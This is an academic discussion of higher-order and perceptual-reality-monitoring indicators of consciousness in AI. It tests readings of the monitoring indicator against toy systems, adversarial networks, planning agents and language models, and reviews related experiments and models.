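A trained neural network usually gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it analyses image files instead of a live camera feed, it may have no spontaneous noise. On the noise reading, it then has nothing to monitor and fails HOT-2. It would be strange if this made it a worse candidate for consciousness than a similar network with a fault that produced random activity.

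It would be just as strange if adding the fault improved its chances. Suppose a detector for red dots reads 0 when there is no dot and 6 when there is one. A programmer adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 to the readings, then a filter that passes only those above 3 and labels them "reliable". The filter makes a mistake about once in 740 readings, so the system performs slightly worse than before. But it now has noisy perception, as HOT-1 requires, and a mechanism that separates reliable representations from noise. It also satisfies the system-relative reading, as long as the added noise is the only thing that misleads it.

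Computers usually generate such noise with a fixed formula, so it is not strictly random. A filter with access to the formula could subtract the noise exactly. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on what information the monitor has.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defines a minimal system as the simplest physical system that satisfies a theory's conditions for consciousness. Theorists can either add requirements, often arbitrary ones, to exclude such systems or accept that many theories imply consciousness in very basic systems. The paper suggests that people find the second option uncomfortable because they associate consciousness with intelligence, probably since the two seem closely linked in animals. So the intuition that a dot detector can't be conscious is weak evidence against a theory that implies it can.

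The dot detector isn't a counterexample to PRM in any case, because HOT-2 is only a necessary condition. It is a problem for using HOT-2 as evidence. In a commentary on *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, sets out how finding an indicator should change the odds that a system is conscious:

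odds after = odds before × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 1% chance of being conscious, and that every conscious system would meet HOT-2. If only one in a hundred unconscious systems met it too, learning that this system met it would raise the chance to about 50%. If half of all unconscious systems met it, the chance would rise only to about 2%. Under the noise reading, programmers can make almost any system meet HOT-2 with a few lines of code, so learning that a system meets it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it is conscious.

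These numbers are invented, and Koch argues that nobody can currently replace them with measured ones. Measuring them would require artificial systems that researchers already knew, on independent grounds, to be conscious or not. Koch also warns that an artificial system might have only an "operational analogue" of the organisation that matters in brains, described too generally to show that the relevant features are present. The dot detector, for example, fits the description "separates signal from noise", but this description leaves out what the separation is for.

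### How HOT-3 changes the verdict

HOT-3 supplies some of what is missing by requiring beliefs and action selection. The dot detector has neither, so it fails HOT-3 and doesn't satisfy PRM's conditions taken together. Defenders of PRM already needed a belief system to explain assertoric force and why a label means "real" at all, so the requirement isn't an arbitrary addition to exclude simple systems.

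The point about labels also affects HOT-2. If nothing relies on the detector's label, the label doesn't mean "reliable", and it's doubtful that the filter monitors reliability at all. HOT-2 and HOT-3 are then not independent, so counting them as separate evidence partly counts the same fact twice. Koch makes the general point that combining indicators requires estimating how they depend on one another.

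Butlin and colleagues suggest how to build a system that relies on such labels. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to determine how much each piece of information influences the next step. The designers could multiply the influence of each perceptual state by the monitor's probability that it is real. Suppose attention gives an imagined door a weight of 0.6 and a perceived wall 0.4, and the monitor's probabilities are 0.1 for the door and 0.9 for the wall. The weights become 0.06 and 0.36, so the wall now has six times the influence of the door. The later stages can't change the monitor's output, so the system could not correct a mistaken label by reasoning, much as people can't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal.

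The multiplication has to apply to the attention weights, as in the example, rather than to the similarity scores from which a Transformer calculates them. Butlin and colleagues describe multiplying the scores, but in a standard Transformer a score of zero still produces a positive weight, and a larger one than a negative score does. A state that the monitor had rejected completely could therefore influence the system more than one it had accepted.

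HOT-3 doesn't solve the problem of minimal systems. Butlin and colleagues say that a system plausibly has to engage in instrumental reasoning to have beliefs, meaning that it works out which actions would achieve its goals, and that this may be enough in this context. A small program that plans routes across a grid, and treats dots labelled "reliable" as obstacles, seems to do this. Its belief system might also count as general, meaning that any belief can bear on any other, since a program with only three kinds of belief might easily meet that condition. Defenders of PRM would have to accept the program as a candidate or specify how much generality they require.

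### Five designs

The four readings disagree about designs that engineers already use or could build with existing methods. The verdicts in the table concern HOT-2 alone.

| Design | Noise reading | Source reading | Reliability reading | System-relative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise filter | Yes | No | Partly, if its output is graded | Yes, if only noise misleads the system |
| Adversarial discriminator | Not guaranteed | Yes, until the generator is perfect | No | Yes, until the generator is perfect |
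| Second network trained on predictability | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if the system does not imagine |
| Planning agent that stores imagined data separately | No | Only if a stored label counts | No | No, because its imagined data can be wrong |
| Language model that tells its own text from its user's | No | Only if markers in the text count | No | Partly |

A noise filter is less contrived in a robot whose camera produces random activity in the dark. What the filter can reject depends on how engineers train it. Butlin and colleagues suggest averaging many noisy representations over time and treating the average as the truth when training the second-order network. This works for errors that cancel out, but a scratch on the lens appears in every image, so it also appears in the average. They also mention comparing a representation with another sense, and moving to see whether the object behaves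 as it should. A monitor that learned from these checks could detect the scratch, and perhaps an imagined object too. It would then satisfy more than the noise reading, even if it had the same structure as the filter.

The adversarial discriminator learns to tell real samples from those of a generator, so it fits the source reading well. Butlin and colleagues report Lau's suggestion that such networks may have both HOT-1 and HOT-2. But if the generator becomes perfect, the best possible discriminator gives every sample a 0.5 probability of being real. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would then label everything it imagined as real, and with a threshold of 0.6, it would label everything it perceived as unreal. Either way, it would lose HOT-2 by getting better at imagining. A defender could reply that a perfect generator is unrealistic, or that HOT-2 requires only a mechanism whose function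 is to discriminate, even if it no longer succeeds. The second reply is risky because it would also attribute HOT-2 to a system whose monitor had never worked.

The discriminator does not clearly satisfy the noise reading either. Its optimal output for a sample depends on how common that sample is in the real data relative to the generated data. Once the generator produces realistic pictures, random static almost never appears in either set, so the training objective does not determine how the discriminator should classify it. The discriminator may still reject static because the generator produced something similar early in training, but it is not guaranteed to keep doing so. It also fits the reliability reading poorly, because if the real data include blurred photographs, it should accept them as readily as sharp ones.

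The predictability network learns to predict upcoming perceptual representations from earlier ones, and treats large errors as a sign that a representation is not veridical. Butlin and colleagues give the example of a falling ball, which is more predictable than a hallucination that comes from random noise. The network should therefore do well if the indicator requires telling perception from noise. But they point out that deliberate imagination can be predictable too, since a pink bear appears when a system decides to imagine one. They suggest using the level of control as another signal, because a monitor that relied on predictability alone would accept the bear as veridical. It would also accept the output of a sensor stuck at one value, and reject the perception of a real balloon bursting.

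The planning agent uses a world model, a network that has learned to predict the results of the agent's actions. The agent can practise on imagined sequences of events, which the program stores separately from its actual experience, so it never mistakes one for the other. The errors that matter are in the world model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open, the sequence is correctly labelled "imagined", but the label doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. To satisfy the system-relative reading, the agent would need to recognise when its imagined sequences were unrealistic. Its designers could, for example, train several world models on the same experience and have the agent give less weight to sequences for which the models' predictions differ. Of the five designs, this one is most clearly suited to HOT-3, since the agent chooses actions by predicting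 their results.

In a conversation, a language model's input includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Telling the two apart is more like recognising one's own voice than recognising one's own imagination. The replies really are in the conversation, even though the model produced them, and either party's text can be true or false. There is little reason to think the text is noisy, and some reason to doubt that reading it is perception. The system-relative verdict is "partly" because confusion about who wrote something can mislead a model. For example, a user might paste in a passage that imitates one of the model's earlier replies, and the model might continue as if it had agreed to something it hadn't.

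### Labels supplied by the architecture

The designs of the planning agent and the language model both provide information about source. The agent's program files each sequence in the right store, and software that runs chat models usually inserts markers that show where each party's turn begins. If HOT-2 requires only that a system distinguish two kinds of state, these labels distinguish them more accurately than any human monitor does.

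People may depend on similar information. A person's monitor could use a signal that they are trying to imagine something, or that their eyes are closed, and neither signal comes from examining the visual activity itself. So a mechanism can use information from elsewhere in the system and still be a monitor.

But the agent's label involves no monitoring, because the program attaches it when creating the data and nothing examines the data afterwards. Separate stores, like a separate brain system for imagination, remove the uncertainty that a monitor would have to resolve, but they don't provide a monitor.

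Researchers could test whether an agent relies only on labels or also monitors content by swapping the labels. They could put an imagined sequence in the store for real experience. If the agent learned from it exactly as it would from a real one, it would be relying entirely on the label. If it gave the sequence less weight because objects in it passed through walls, it would be monitoring the content as well. For a language model, they could swap the markers that show who wrote each passage and see whether the model still treated its own words as its own.

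HOT-3 does not settle this question, because an agent could be strongly disposed to rely on whatever is in its "real" store, even if no monitoring process put it there. The label "real" may get its meaning from how the system uses it, but that use does not show that monitoring produced the label.

Kawato and Cortese (2021) raise a related objection in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*: an adversarial discriminator learns from examples already labelled as real or false. In an artificial network, the training program supplies the labels. If the brain has a discriminator, something in the brain would have to supply them, and it would already need to tell apart activity that represents the world from activity that doesn't. Kawato and Cortese compare this to assuming a homunculus, a little person inside the head who does what the theory was supposed to explain.

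The objection is less serious if the brain sometimes has clear evidence of the source. A person who closes their eyes and pictures a dot could learn what imagined dots are like, then apply the lesson when the source is less obvious. A discriminator that needs labels while it learns can still work without them later. But the objection shows that the analogy with adversarial networks leaves out an important part of the explanation.

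Kawato and Cortese propose a model that needs no such labels. It has many modules, each of which handles one level of processing in one sense or type of movement. In the visual modules, one part infers what is in the world from sensory activity, and another works in the opposite direction, generating the activity that the inferred object should produce. If the module suits the situation, the two parts should agree. The model combines their mismatch with the error in predicting reward:

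e² = mismatch² + w × (reward prediction error)²

Here w determines how much the reward error counts. Each module then gets a "responsibility" λ, which is larger when its error is smaller:

λ = exp(−e²/σ²) / sum of exp(−e²/σ²) over all modules

σ determines how sharply responsibility falls as the error grows. At higher levels, the model also multiplies this value by a learned estimate of which modules are likely to be appropriate. Finally, it calculates how evenly the responsibilities are spread, a quantity called entropy:

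S = −sum of λ × ln λ over all modules

On this model, a person is conscious of what a module represents only when entropy is low, which happens when one module has much more responsibility than the rest.

As a monitor for HOT-2, the model comes closest to the reliability reading, but it measures a module's reliability only relative to the other modules. Suppose there are three modules, σ is 1 and the learned estimate favours none of them. If their values of e² are 0, 3 and 3, the best module gets 91% of the responsibility and entropy is 0.37. If the values are 10, 13 and 13, the result is the same, although every module now fits badly. If all three fit perfectly, entropy reaches its maximum of 1.10, and the model implies that the person is conscious of nothing. Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that no module is appropriate, but it can also mean that several are equally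 good. To find out whether a representation is accurate, an engineer would have to check the size of the errors as well as the entropy.

### A test of monitoring by confidence

Experiments on artificial agents have begun to measure monitoring directly. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents that acted on a 7-by-7 grid and trained them to imitate a program that supplied target actions. Some had only a "global workspace", a memory with four slots whose contents influenced the choice of action. Others also had a self-model, which received a summary of the workspace, the agent's memory state, its intended actions and two measures of uncertainty, but no direct visual input. The agent used the self-model's output to rate confidence.

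Phua then disabled the self-model in an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see what it contributes. The agents performed their task largely as well as before, but their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight.

The measure of monitoring was type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about accuracy, and 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Phua calls this calibration, but calibration usually means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Halving every confidence rating would change calibration in that sense but not the AUROC.

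The experiment therefore tests something close to the reliability reading, though for decisions more than for perceptual states. It doesn't test the source reading, because it didn't measure whether the agents could tell imagined from perceived input. The result also follows partly from the design. The confidence ratings depended on the self-model, and Phua did not reconnect them to another source after the ablation, so it would have been surprising if they had remained informative. The more interesting finding is that the agents still performed well without the component that tracked their accuracy.

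Another of Phua's experiments bears on the noise reading. When noise entered the agents' internal states, the workspace spread it through the system, and agents with only a workspace became fragile. Agents that also had a self-model were robust, but they remained so in a control where the self-model was switched off and they read directly from the workspace. Something other than the self-model therefore protected them from noise. This shows that an agent can have a component that tracks its accuracy and yet resist noise for a different reason.

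Phua describes the statistics as a proof of concept. Each condition had at most 20 training runs, and some controls had only five. The paper is about access, meaning the availability of information for report and action, and Phua states that the agents are not conscious.

### Confidence without experience

Another objection to the reliability reading is that ordinary neural networks already estimate confidence, and some give no answer when the estimate is low. A spam filter may give a message a 97% probability of being spam, but it isn't plausible that the filter has a higher-order experience of being confident. If such an estimate were enough for HOT-2, the indicator would apply to much everyday software.

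Defenders of PRM can reply that their theory requires a higher-order representation, not a higher-order experience, and that the monitor's output need not be conscious. They can also say that the filter's 97% estimate is about the message, whereas HOT-2 requires a monitor to represent the system's own perceptual states. But both kinds of estimate could be the same number, so something else must distinguish them.

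One possible test is to disturb the system's internal activity while keeping the input the same. A monitor of the system's own states should then report lower reliability, while an estimate that concerned only the input should not change. But people do not pass this test consistently. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex made them less accurate but more confident, so a test strict enough to exclude the spam filter might also exclude people.

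The objection is therefore stronger against the reliability reading of HOT-2 than against PRM as a whole, since the theory also requires the monitor's output to guide beliefs and action (HOT-3). But this requirement does not fully resolve the doubt that higher-order representations produce experience at all. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026) notes that higher-order theorists have been pressed to say whether re-representation in the prefrontal cortex is sufficient for experience or merely enables people to report it. The paper proposes instead that conscious access requires the brain to translate continuous sensory activity into discrete symbols. On that account, a system could have an excellent confidence signal and still lack conscious access if it did not perform this translation.

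### Beliefs and monitoring in language models

Butlin and colleagues caution that a system's architecture, training and behaviour may not reveal whether it has an indicator, so researchers may have to examine its internal representations. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, did this for HOT-3 with the language models Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They gave the models questions with claims that conflicted with the right answer. For example, a model might read that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then be asked to name the capital. In other versions, they attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post or instructed the model to treat the user's input as authoritative.

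The researchers defined a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to an input. To measure how dominant "Paris" was, they took the model's internal state at each layer and each step of its reasoning, inserted it into a separate run of the same model, and checked whether the resulting text contained the word. If "Paris" appeared for 30% of the states and "New York" for 10%, Paris was ahead by 20 percentage points.

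The source of the claim and the instructions both affected which answer was dominant, and dominance predicted the model's final answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues steered the model's choice 66.7% to 85.4% of the time by amplifying one of the answers internally. The models could also learn from examples to predict how dominant their own internal answers were, often well above chance. The researchers take these results as evidence of belief-guided agency and metacognitive monitoring but do not claim to have tested for consciousness.

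The steering results are good evidence that these internal representations affect what the models do. It is less clear that they are beliefs, because a model might represent New York strongly while explaining why it is the wrong answer. Averaging over the whole response reduces the effect of brief mentions, but a long rebuttal could still produce a high score.

The evidence that monitoring guides the beliefs is weaker. HOT-3 requires a system to update its beliefs because of its monitor's output. The study shows that a claim's stated source affects the models' answers and, separately, that the models can report how dominant an answer is. It does not show that the reports, or the process behind them, cause that effect, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say only that beliefs may be updated this way.

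The quantity the models reported also differs from what any of the four readings of HOT-2 requires. A model could report correctly that "New York" was dominant without registering that it was wrong. Giving less weight to a Reddit post than to an encyclopedia requires a model to assess someone else's testimony, as people do when they read a newspaper, but not its own perceptual states.

To test whether a language model monitors the source of its text, researchers could put the same false claim in the user's message in one condition and in the model's own earlier reply in another. They could then remove or swap the markers that show who wrote what. If the claim's influence depended only on the markers, the model would be relying on a label supplied by its software. If the influence still depended on who had written the claim, the model would have to be detecting its own writing some other way.
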